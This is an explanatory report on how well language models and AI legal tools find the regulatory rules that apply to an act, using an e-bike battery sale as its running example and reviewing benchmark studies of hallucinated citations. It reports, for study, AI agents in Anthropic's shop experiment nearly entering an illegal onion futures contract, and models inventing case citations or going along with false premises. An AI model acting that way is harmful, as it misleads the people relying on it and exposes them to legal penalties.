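# How accurately language models and AI legal research tools find the regulatory rules that apply

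## What finding an applicable rule involves, and how errors are counted

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer legal questions for lawyers, businesses and the public. Companies also run them as agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions such as sending emails, placing orders or agreeing to contracts. To stay within the law, an agent must find out which rules apply before it acts. An applicable rule is a provision of a statute, regulation or local ordinance that governs a given act at a given place and time. Most business acts are governed by several rules, some of them obscure. Researchers have tested parts of this ability in chatbots, commercial legal research software and agents that search the web. Their figures are hard to compare, mostly because the studies count different things as errors.

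Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop in Pennsylvania tells an agent to list a spare 500-watt-hour e-bike battery online, sell it and ship it to a buyer in Brooklyn. Federal, state and city rules all bear on this sale, and they take different forms. Statutes are laws passed by Congress or a state legislature. Regulations are binding rules that government agencies write under powers granted by statute, and the federal ones are collected in the Code of Federal Regulations. Cities and counties pass ordinances, which New York City calls "local laws", and collect them in local codes.

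A federal regulation, section 173.185 of title 49, covers the shipping, and the government keeps the text up to date online in the eCFR's *Lithium cells and batteries*. The requirements are lighter for batteries of up to 100 watt-hours, and for batteries of up to 300 watt-hours if the parcel travels only by road or rail and carries a warning mark. A 500-watt-hour battery qualifies for neither exception, so the shop needs packaging that meets United Nations performance standards, along with hazardous-materials papers, labels and staff training.

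The sale itself falls under § 495-a of New York's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Sale of lithium-ion batteries and second-use lithium-ion batteries* (2024). Nobody may sell an e-bike battery unless an accredited laboratory has certified it to UL 2849 or UL 2271, two standards from the American testing company UL, to the European standard EN 15194, or to another standard the state has approved. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 50* (2024) amended § 20-610 of the city's code, under which a replacement battery needs certification to UL 2271 or to another standard that the city's consumer department has adopted by rule. The online listing must show the certification, and the seller must keep proof of it for three years. A battery with only the European certificate therefore meets the state's requirement but not the city's, unless the department has adopted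 that standard.

### The five steps of a legality check

A complete check has five steps: noticing that a rule may exist, finding it, confirming that it is in force and covers the relevant location, applying it to the facts, and judging whether anything is missing.

A model has to notice that a rule might apply before it can search for one, and nothing in the shop owner's instruction mentions law. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real failure at this step. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had Claude models run a small shop in its offices. An employee proposed fixing a price now for a large amount of onions in January. A second agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive, drew up terms (400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling the difference from the January price), and both agents were ready to go ahead. Then another employee told them about the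 Onion Futures Act, a 1958 federal law that bans such contracts. No one had asked the models whether onion futures are legal. A model asked directly would probably have answered correctly, since the act is well-known legal trivia and the shopkeeping agent had web search. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, now well behind the best, and staff often tried to trip them up, so the episode shows that this failure happens, but not how often.

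Finding the applicable rules is harder than it looks because the three texts share little vocabulary. The federal text deals with "lithium cells and batteries", the state's with a "bicycle with electric assist", and the city's with a "storage battery for a powered bicycle". None uses the word "e-bike". Section numbers also change. New York has had two different sections numbered 391-cc, according to Public.Law's *Sale of bicycles with electric assist and micromobility devices*. A bill in the New York State Senate proposed moving one of them, a rule on operating manuals, to § 495-d, where that rule now stands. A model that learned the old number may direct its reader to the wrong section.

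Whether a rule is in force depends on the date. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products* (June 2026) proposes a national standard that would cover replacement packs like the one in the example. A bill giving the commission authority to create such a standard had passed both houses of Congress and was awaiting the president's signature on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Federal lithium-ion battery safety standards bill one step closer to passage* (2026). On that date neither the proposal nor the bill was binding on sellers, so an agent that reported a federal safety standard for e-bike batteries would have been wrong. A final federal rule could also displace some state and local requirements, according to *Electric Scooters and e-Bikes*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond,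 so the right answer for Brooklyn could change even if the city's code did not. Package marks can expire too, and shippers of smaller batteries may use the older version of the federal mark only until 31 December 2026.

It is also unclear whether the law applies to sellers outside New York City. A rule notice from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) describes the law as covering batteries distributed or sold in the city, and § 20-610 doesn't mention sellers elsewhere. A Pennsylvania shop that mails a battery to Brooklyn probably sells it in the city, but a careful lawyer would check before telling the owner either way.

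Applying a rule means comparing its text with the facts. Here, an agent compares the battery's 500 watt-hours with the limits of 100 and 300, and the battery's certificate with each list of standards. It has no similar text for judging whether a rule is missing. An agent that has found § 173.185, § 495-a and § 20-610 has one rule from each level of government and might well stop there. It would have missed § 495-d, in the New York State Senate's *Operating manuals for micromobility devices, bicycles with electric assist* (2025), which requires that the buyer also get a manual printed in English and the three other languages most common among New Yorkers with limited English. Reading the five-section contents list in the New York State Senate's *Batteries For Micromobility Devices, Bicycles With Electric Assist, and Limited Use Motorcycles* (2025) would reveal the manual requirement. The city's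 own guide would not, since DCWP's *Inspection Checklist* (2024) lists only city requirements and carries a notice that it is not exhaustive. A tool can also hedge or decline to answer at this point, if it can tell that it should.

Most tests start partway through this sequence. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) report that every legal benchmark they know of (a fixed set of test questions with reference answers) uses questions that legal experts have already prepared by ordering the facts and removing irrelevant ones. They name LegalBench, which covers spotting issues and applying rules; LEXam, which uses law-school exams; and LegalBench-RAG, which tests the retrieval of passages. A test that supplies the question doesn't measure whether a system would have noticed it. If the test also supplies the legal text, it doesn't measure whether the system can find the rule,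 only whether it can apply it.

In a small experiment, Lou and Shin also added typing errors or sentences of scenic description to 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, and the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. The models were already old, and Lou and Shin draw no firm conclusion. This experiment didn't test whether models notice that a legal question arises either, because they were still given the question. Other work only partly covers whether a rule is in force and applies in the relevant place. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) compared two benchmarks of legal answers, LegalHalBench and CitaLaw, and found that they account for jurisdiction and date only to the extent that the chosen questions and source texts happen to determine them.

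### Omission, fabrication and misgrounding

An omission error is a failure to report an applicable rule. A fabricated authority is a cited case, statute or section that does not exist. A misgrounded answer cites a real source that does not support its claim. In the battery sale, an agent that never mentions § 20-610 has made an omission error. If it cites "§ 495-k", it has fabricated an authority, since the article ends at § 495-d. If it cites § 495-a as proof that the European certificate is sufficient in Brooklyn, its answer is misgrounded.

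These errors can occur together, as in an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days, but 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. A "yes" that cites (A) is misgrounded and omits the governing rule. The citation is real and on topic, so a checker that tests only whether it exists would pass it. Taranukhin and Shwartz labelled 18 sample answers to show that graders can separate such cases, but they wrote the answers themselves, so the exercise doesn't measure any real system's error rate.

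Some errors are much harder to catch than others. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up § 495-k and find nothing there. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed papers citing non-existent cases from ChatGPT. The other side and the judge could not find the cases, and the court imposed sanctions in 2023. A misgrounded answer takes longer to catch, because somebody has to read the source and compare it with the claim. An omission leaves nothing to look up. An answer that leaves out the city ordinance can be true in every sentence, and it looks the same as it would if the city had no ordinance. The only way to find the omission is to repeat the search more thoroughly, which is the work the shop owner was hoping to avoid. An agent, meanwhile, acts on what it finds, perhaps many times, and under § 495-a each uncertified battery counts as a separate violation.

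Published error rates often leave out missed rules. Many studies report a rate of legal hallucination, meaning false or misgrounded statements about the law, though definitions vary. A tool could miss half the applicable law without making any such statement, so its hallucination rate could still be zero. The grading scheme that Taranukhin and Shwartz propose has some of the same weakness because it starts from the claims in an answer, which don't cover the rules the answer omits. However, their benchmark records list acceptable authorities, which a grader could use to spot omissions.

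### Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy

Suppose ten rules apply to some act, and a tool reports eight rules, of which six apply. Precision is the share of reported rules that apply, here 6/8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of applicable rules that the tool found, here 6/10, or 0.60. The four applicable rules it missed are omission errors, so the omission rate is one minus recall, or 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67, and it is much closer to the lower of the two when they are far apart.

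Accuracy is the share of the tool's yes-or-no judgements that are right. Calculating it also requires the number of rules the tool could have reported, which is 100 in this example. The table compares this tool with one that always answers "yes, there is a rule" and one that always answers no.

| | Tool in the example | Always "yes" | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules reported | 8 | 100 | 0 |
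| Reported, and they apply | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Reported, but they do not apply | 2 | 90 | 0 |
| Applicable but missed | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Rightly left out | 88 | 0 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.10 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The tool that always answers yes has perfect recall but is useless, because the shop owner gets 100 rules to read and 90 of them are irrelevant. The tool that always answers no would let an agent do anything, yet its accuracy is 0.90. With 1,000 candidate rules, its accuracy would be 0.99, because most rules do not apply to most acts.

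A tool that always answers "yes" scores well when most of the right answers are yes. In a multi-jurisdiction survey, researchers ask the same legal question about every state. If 45 of the 50 states have a rule, answering yes every time gives a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.95. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the right answer was yes.

The figures also depend on what the test's designers count as one rule. An agent that finds three of the four provisions that apply to the battery sale has a recall of 0.75 if each section counts once. If packaging, shipping papers, the listing, the record-keeping and the manual count separately, the same answer gets a different score. The ground truth, meaning the reference answers that graders score the tool against, may also contain errors. If the answer key's author decided that § 20-610 does not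 apply to a seller in Pennsylvania, a tool that reports the section as a precaution loses precision.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which suits a search engine better than an agent about to act. For the bicycle shop, a false alarm takes a few minutes to read, while a missed rule can lead to a fine or, with an uncertified battery, a fire. Recall therefore matters more, but precision must be high enough that somebody will still read the list.

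### Answering from memory, from documents and by searching

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and it stores what it learns in billions of numerical weights. In a closed-book test, the model answers from those weights alone, without any search. It generates a section number the same way it generates other text, as a likely continuation of what came before, so a citation can look correct but refer to a provision that doesn't exist. The weights also contain nothing about events later than the training data, such as the Senate passing a bill last month.

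In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program compares the question with the passages in a collection and adds the best matches to the model's input, and the model answers from those. This makes fabrication less likely but does less to prevent omissions. The collection may include federal and state law but no city codes, or the program may rank the city's passage on "storage batteries" too low for a question about e-bikes. In either case, the model never receives the ordinance.

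A search agent is a model that chooses its own searches, reads the results and searches again before answering. It can therefore follow leads that a single round of retrieval would not. For instance, Section 495-d ends with a clause that keeps the rules of "any locality" in force, so an agent that reads it has a reason to check the city's code. The agent also has to decide when to stop searching, without a list of the applicable rules to check its findings against.

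## Why language models remember rare rules worse than famous ones

Language models recall a fact more reliably when it appears often in their training text. Researchers have shown this for encyclopedia facts and academic references. It probably holds for regulations too, but the evidence is thinner. Most regulations seem to belong to the long tail of facts and rules that people rarely write about.

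Repetition helps a model remember a fact because each fragment of training text nudges the model's weights slightly towards predicting that fragment. A fact that appears thousands of times nudges them in the same direction each time, while later text can overwrite the single nudge from a fact that appears once. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia's survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this gradient dilution. It lists local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts among the subjects on which models often give false answers.

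### Early experiments on frequency and recall

The classic experiment is in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). For trivia questions such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (numerical weights), answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten such documents existed and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The counts are rough, since only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

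Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder. Human annotators who could read the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, which the first model could hardly answer anyway. This is good evidence that the documents cause the difference in accuracy.

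*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead. It tested ten models on 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. The paper concluded that making models larger mostly improves their recall of popular facts.

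Kandpal and colleagues were somewhat more optimistic about larger models. Accuracy on rare questions rose slowly, by roughly the same number of points for each tenfold increase in parameters. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM, to match humans on rare questions. All these models are now very old, so it is more useful to look at how the trend has changed since.

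### Whether larger models have closed the gap

Newer models have narrowed the gap between rare and famous facts a good deal, and recall many facts that earlier models could not. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of a student hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could say that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

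Li tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have become much better at reasoning. Li's explanation is that a model can compress a method of reasoning but has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year someone founded a museum. Section numbers and dollar thresholds seem to be such facts. Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the link between size and accuracy look tidier than it is.

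Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. They fitted an equation to the results for 16 of the models:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The ratio of the two coefficients implies that making a model ten times larger helps about as much as having 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works, compared with 0.90 on climate change. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the school dropout topic would take about 50 trillion parameters,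 some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

That estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates far beyond the models in the fit, and the contrast between 0.90 and 0.43 rests on two topics with at most ten references each. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works (0.02). For this model, the curve seems to have mostly flattened over the range that Smith and colleagues tested. These results don't show whether it stays flat outside that range, where a town's sign ordinance might fall.

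A model may also store a fact but fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished failures to store a fact from failures to recall it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point just before the fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. Then they asked about the same fact in ordinary questions without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking (generating intermediate text before the answer) they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Recall was lower for rare facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 85% from the most-viewed. With thinking, it recalled about 83% and 96%.

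GPT-5 also recalled fewer stored facts when a question reversed the order of the source text (74%) than when it followed that order (83%), although thinking removed most of this difference. In multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder. This may matter in law, where a code gives a section number and then the requirement, while an agent starts from an action and needs the section. A model might therefore recognise § 20-610 as relevant when shown the text, yet fail to bring it up unprompted. However, Calderon and colleagues tested only Wikipedia facts, so applying their result to statutes is a guess.

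These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because they cover subjects of differing obscurity. Anything with a Wikipedia page is fairly well documented, whereas Li's hardest questions include some about researchers whose work has 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters is unreliable on those. New York's battery law, which has had press coverage and attention from law firms, may resemble a subject with a minor Wikipedia page. If so, the model has probably stored the law, and thinking should help the model recall it. A rule that exists only in a small town's online code is more like the obscure researchers, and thinking can't help if the model never stored the rule. All three studies predate the models released in the autumn of 2026, which may remember more obscure facts.

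### The bound based on facts seen once

There is also a mathematical argument that some false answers follow from the first stage of training, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and Vempala proved the original result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that respond to questions and sometimes say "I don't know".

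The extended version assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so nobody could work out one from the others. Birthdays are the usual example. It also assumes that each question has one right answer and many plausible wrong ones, and that questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Finally, it assumes that the model is approximately calibrated, which here means that its output puts about as much probability on likely answers as the training text does. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, tends to meet this last condition because its training rewards matching the text.

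The bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training text. This comes from a statistical idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the statements in a sample concern something the sample mentions only once, the next statement has roughly a one-in-five chance of concerning something new. Each new question put to a base model has the same chance of concerning a fact it hasn't seen. The model can't work out the answer to such a question, but it gives one anyway because people in its training text usually do.

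Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements that each give one rule for one place, and 20 million of them are the only statement of their rule. The singleton rate is 0.20. Suppose also that each question has 1,000 plausible wrong answers. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues holds with a probability of at least 99%, and works out as follows:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

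error rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.002 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

N is the number of statements and δ is the amount by which the model departs from calibration. A well-calibrated base model would therefore give false answers at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of rules. If instead a fifth of all distinct rules appeared once and the rest appeared ten times each, the rules that appear once would make up only one statement in 41, and with the same corrections the bound would fall below 1%. But an agent that works mostly in small towns would ask about rare rules far more often than the training text discusses them, and its error rate could be much higher than the bound.

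Regulations are only partly arbitrary, so these results may not fit them well. States copy one another's rules, and a model can often guess the gist of a rule from similar ones. Many regulations also appear on several websites, although developers try to remove duplicates from training text. Kalai and Vempala note that most academic references appear in many places, so the bound gives no reason for models to invent them, yet models have done so. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Made-up section numbers may well have the same cause, in which case the bound is not the main explanation for them. None of these papers estimates the singleton rate for regulations.

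The bound also does not show that finished products must give false answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could avoid errors completely by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know". The second stage of training can teach a model to abstain, though they argue that models still guess because most tests reward guessing. A search can also supply a rule that was missing from the model's training data. More important for an agent, the bound covers false statements but not omissions.

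### Why regulations probably lie in the tail

State statutes and regulations alone run to about four million sections in the collection Hariri and Ho (2025) assembled for *AI for Statutory Simplification*, and city and county codes add more. Lawyers, journalists and judges discuss a small fraction of these sections often and most of them hardly ever. Attention to court cases is similarly uneven, and Dahl and colleagues found that models did worse on cases from lower courts and on less prominent cases.

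Different states' rules can also be nearly identical. Hariri and Ho note that Colorado and the federal government use almost the same words to define an employer, partly as someone who had at least one worker on 20 days, each in a different calendar week. This repetition helps a model learn the general idea, but it probably makes it harder to remember which state has which threshold, because the texts look so alike. In *CLaw* (2025), a test of Chinese statutes, DeepSeek-R1 made errors that may reflect this problem. When reciting statutes from memory, it sometimes mixed in text from other articles or changed small details that altered the legal meaning.

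Rules also change often. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend almost six months on each annual update of their comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. For years after an amendment, copies of the old text may outnumber copies of the new one online, so a model can strongly remember a rule that is no longer in force.

Some direct tests of legal memory are consistent with this account but do not prove it. In *GRACE* (2026), a test on Canadian law, two models that answered without being given the statutes cited 10% and 17% of the sections used in the reference answers. Both models had only four billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to leading models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), four of the ten hardest free-text questions asked for the exact article of a 2022 statute on conciliation. Those questions could have been hard either because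 the statute is new or because it is obscure. *CLaw* reports that accuracy for individual paragraphs averaged about a third of accuracy for whole articles.

Some tests also don't measure recall of rare rules. *GPBam* (2026), a German benchmark, asks models to recite provisions from memory, but its two sets contain the 100 provisions that appear in the most court decisions and those cited most in sample exam solutions. A high score would be little evidence that a model remembers a small town's fire code. A better test would count how often each regulation appears in an open training corpus and then compare recall for common and rare ones, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia. Until someone does this, the claim that models remember obscure regulations less well is an inference from other kinds of facts, though a fairly strong one, since the training process is the same.

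### Why search does not remove the effect

Search helps models most with the facts they remember worst. On the 4,000 least popular questions, Mallen and colleagues found that a model with 2.7 billion parameters and access to retrieved Wikipedia passages beat GPT-3 without them. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy was highest on the rarest questions. So rarity does little harm once a model has the right text, and the difficulty is finding that text.

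Retrieval programs have a milder version of the same weakness. Kandpal and colleagues tested BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and found it somewhat less likely to return a passage with the answer when the fact was rare. They searched Wikipedia, where a rare fact at least tends to have its own page. In a legal collection, the passage for Colorado has dozens of near-copies from other states, so the search could easily rank the wrong state's rule first.

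Ordinary people also don't use the words that statutes use. The battery rules, for example, never mention an "e-bike". Hariri and Ho describe a Chinese dataset, STARD, with 1,543 questions from people without legal training and about 55,000 statutory articles. The best search method that its creators tried had a recall of 0.907 within the top 100 results, so it missed about 9% of the relevant articles even in a list far longer than most systems pass to a model. Difficulties other than vocabulary may have caused some of these misses, and the recall figure doesn't separate the causes.

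A search agent can partly get around this by trying several phrasings or by reading a guide that gives the official term. But it generates those phrasings from the same memory that is weak on rare rules. An agent that partly recalls New York's battery law will search for it by name, while one that doesn't may search for "shipping lithium batteries", find the federal regulation and stop.

An agent may also never search. Mallen and colleagues built a system that retrieved passages only when the subject of a question was unpopular, which cut costs and improved accuracy. This would work less well for law than for trivia, where an obscure subject is a sign of an obscure answer, because a common act can fall under an obscure legal rule. For example, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent was ready to agree a price for onions, and nothing about that act suggests that a search is necessary.

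## Tests of what chatbots know about law without searching

An agent that never searches relies entirely on what its model remembers, which closed-book tests measure. In 2023, leading chatbots gave false answers to most questions about randomly chosen court cases. By late 2026, the best models almost never invented a statute section. Models have clearly improved, but the researchers also asked different questions and defined errors differently.

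### Questions about federal court cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where most cases begin. They balanced the sample across years and regions, so it includes many old and obscure cases. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

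The researchers wrote 14 types of question and sorted them by difficulty. The easy ones asked whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is or who wrote the opinion. The moderate ones required some knowledge of the opinion. They asked whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, or asked for the year the Supreme Court overruled the case, a quotation from the opinion or another case it cites. The hard ones asked whether two cases agree, or asked for a case's facts, its procedural history before and after the decision, its core legal question or its central holding (the rule the court laid down).

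For nine of the question types, Dahl and colleagues could compare each answer with databases of case records. The other five have no such record, so the researchers put each question to a model twice, with some randomness in the output, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. A contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, but the method misses false answers that are consistent with each other, so it gives only a lower bound on the error rate. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked 300 of the answers about central holdings by hand and confirmed only 42 as correct.

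Dahl and colleagues define a legal hallucination as an answer that conflicts with the facts, and they don't count refusals. Across the nine types of question with checkable answers, the hallucination rate was 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5, 72% for PaLM 2 and 88% for Llama 2. The table gives GPT-4's share of false answers for some of the questions.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
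|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| What is the central holding? (lower bound) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

GPT-4 knew almost none of the citations of district court cases, although its low hallucination rate on them made it seem to know them best. It declined to answer 73% of those questions, got 27% wrong, and got about one in a thousand right. For Supreme Court cases, it declined 17% and got about 14% right. A model that often declines to answer can therefore have a low hallucination rate while knowing almost none of the answers. When asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed, GPT-4 did little better than chance.

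All four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Part of this gap comes from the questions, because a Supreme Court case's citation reveals which court decided it, while a district court case could come from any of 94 courts. Dahl and colleagues also ranked Supreme Court cases by prominence, based on how other cases cite them, and found that error rates for every model except Llama 2 fell sharply only for the most prominent tenth. Models did worst on the oldest and newest cases and best on those from 1953 to 1969, so a model's knowledge of a legal subject may be some years out of date.

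Differences between regions were smaller. Averaged over the models, error rates for the courts of appeals ranged from roughly 68% to 76%. They were among the lowest for the courts that cover New York and California, and highest for the D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the challenges to federal regulations.

Dahl and colleagues also tested questions with false premises. Some asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, and others asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case that it has never overruled. GPT-4 answered as if the premise were true 69% of the time, GPT-3.5 52% and PaLM 2 99%. Llama 2 did so only 2% of the time, but often because it answered that the case or the judge didn't exist. When its prompt included example questions, Llama 2 answered that none of the real cases in the sample existed.

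People who instruct an agent make false assumptions too. The bicycle shop's owner might ask which section of the New York City code exempts sellers in other states. Section 20-610 contains no such exemption, and if a model invented one, the owner would have no reason to look further. The models were also overconfident, which makes such errors harder to notice.

These results provide little direct evidence about regulations. Every question named a case, whereas an agent starts with an act and has to find the rule that applies to it. Many questions asked for details such as a judge's name, which don't affect what the law requires. A model can't work out such details from other knowledge, as it often can with the gist of a regulation. But regulations are harder in one way, because agencies amend them, while the text of an old decision stays the same. The effect of prominence is the finding most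 likely to hold for regulations, because it matches evidence on rare facts in other fields.

### Reciting and locating statutes

In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested GPT-3's memory of the US Code, the official collection of federal statutes. They tested it in both directions on ten random sections from each of the Code's 53 titles (subject volumes).

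GPT-3 was first given the text of a section and asked where it came from. It named the right title and section for 68 of the 530, or 13%. For another 50%, it named the right title but the wrong section. Of 250 wrong section numbers, 100 were within nine of the right one. GPT-3 did far better on nine sections central to personal income tax, identifying eight exactly. People write about those sections often, so this result fits the pattern for other frequently repeated facts.

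Blair-Stanek and colleagues then gave GPT-3 a section number and asked for the text. It never recited a section exactly, though its answers had the style and numbering of real statutes. To test whether the answers captured the gist, they compared each one with every section in the same title. The requested section was the closest match in only 8 of 530 cases. On average it ranked about halfway down the list, as it would by chance.

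GPT-3 is old, and models have improved a lot at this task. In *CLaw*, the best model in 2025 recited 58.8% of Chinese statutory articles correctly. It would be worth repeating the US Code test on current models, preferably with state and local codes included. *BLT* (2023) also uses sections of the US Code, but it puts the text in the prompt and asks the model to find or cite a passage, so it tests reading rather than memory.

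### Case citations in newer models

Liu and colleagues tracked made-up case citations across eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from the first GPT-3.5 model to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They gave each model the same 92 drafting tasks, which asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found such citations. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one.

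A citation counted as hallucinated if the case doesn't exist, or if the volume and page number belong to a case with a different name. Real cases that fail to support the argument did not count, so the rates are lower bounds on the overall rate of citation errors. The hallucination rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

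Newer models tend to cite less famous cases, which are probably harder to recall. The typical case GPT-3.5 cited had over 500 citations in other opinions, compared with 105 for one of the GPT-4o models. This may explain why the rate didn't fall further, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, since the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases.

Newer models also put more citations in each document. Documents averaged about 11 citations across the whole experiment. If a document had 11 citations and errors were independent, GPT-5.1 would have about a 53% chance of hallucinating at least one, compared with 13% for the best GPT-4o model. The true figures are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same documents.

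In a much harder test, *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave 21 models legal questions from 1,000 US court opinions and asked them to name, from memory, the cases that the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 of 6.8 out of 100. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers named specific cases rather than expressing uncertainty.

The scores understate the models' ability. A court may cite a dozen or more cases, and a model is marked wrong if it names a relevant case that the court did not cite. The prompt also told models to list citations directly, which encourages guessing. When Chen and colleagues told three small models not to guess, one declined 37% of the time, one 30% and one only 2%, and none got better at naming the right cases.

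Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are much better at checking citations than at producing them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a model that marked every citation as wrong, without correcting any, would score 40 out of 100 on the task of finding errors in citations. All but one of the models scored between 41 and 59.

In late 2026, by contrast, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections of Thai statutes it cited from memory, and that Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940.

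### Why the newer results differ so much

Better models are part of the explanation. In the same Thai test, weak models invented many sections when asked the same questions about the same law. GPT-5.1 is about a year older than Claude Fable 5.2, so newer models might do much better on Liu and colleagues' drafting tasks.

It is also harder to invent a statute section than a case. The articles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, run from 1 to 99, so any guess in that range is a real article. To cite a real case, a model has to match the names, volume and page. Bad guesses therefore tend to produce misgrounded answers for statutes and fabricated authorities for cases.

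*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models, which cited 5,140 numbered provisions. Only 1.6% of these provisions did not exist, but another 45.2% were real and did not support the claim, so a count of invented provisions would have missed nearly all the errors. The best model, GPT-5.4, cited the right provision 90.3% of the time, so strong models make fewer errors of both kinds. Still, the near-zero counts of invented sections for Thai law don't by themselves show that the models cited the right sections, or all of them.

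The way researchers ask for citations also affects the results. A legal brief needs citations, and a request to draft one offers no natural place to say "I don't know". When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the citations of district court cases, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the share of questions it declined from 39% to 73%. Its hallucination rate fell from 61% to 27%, although it answered almost none of the questions correctly with either prompt.

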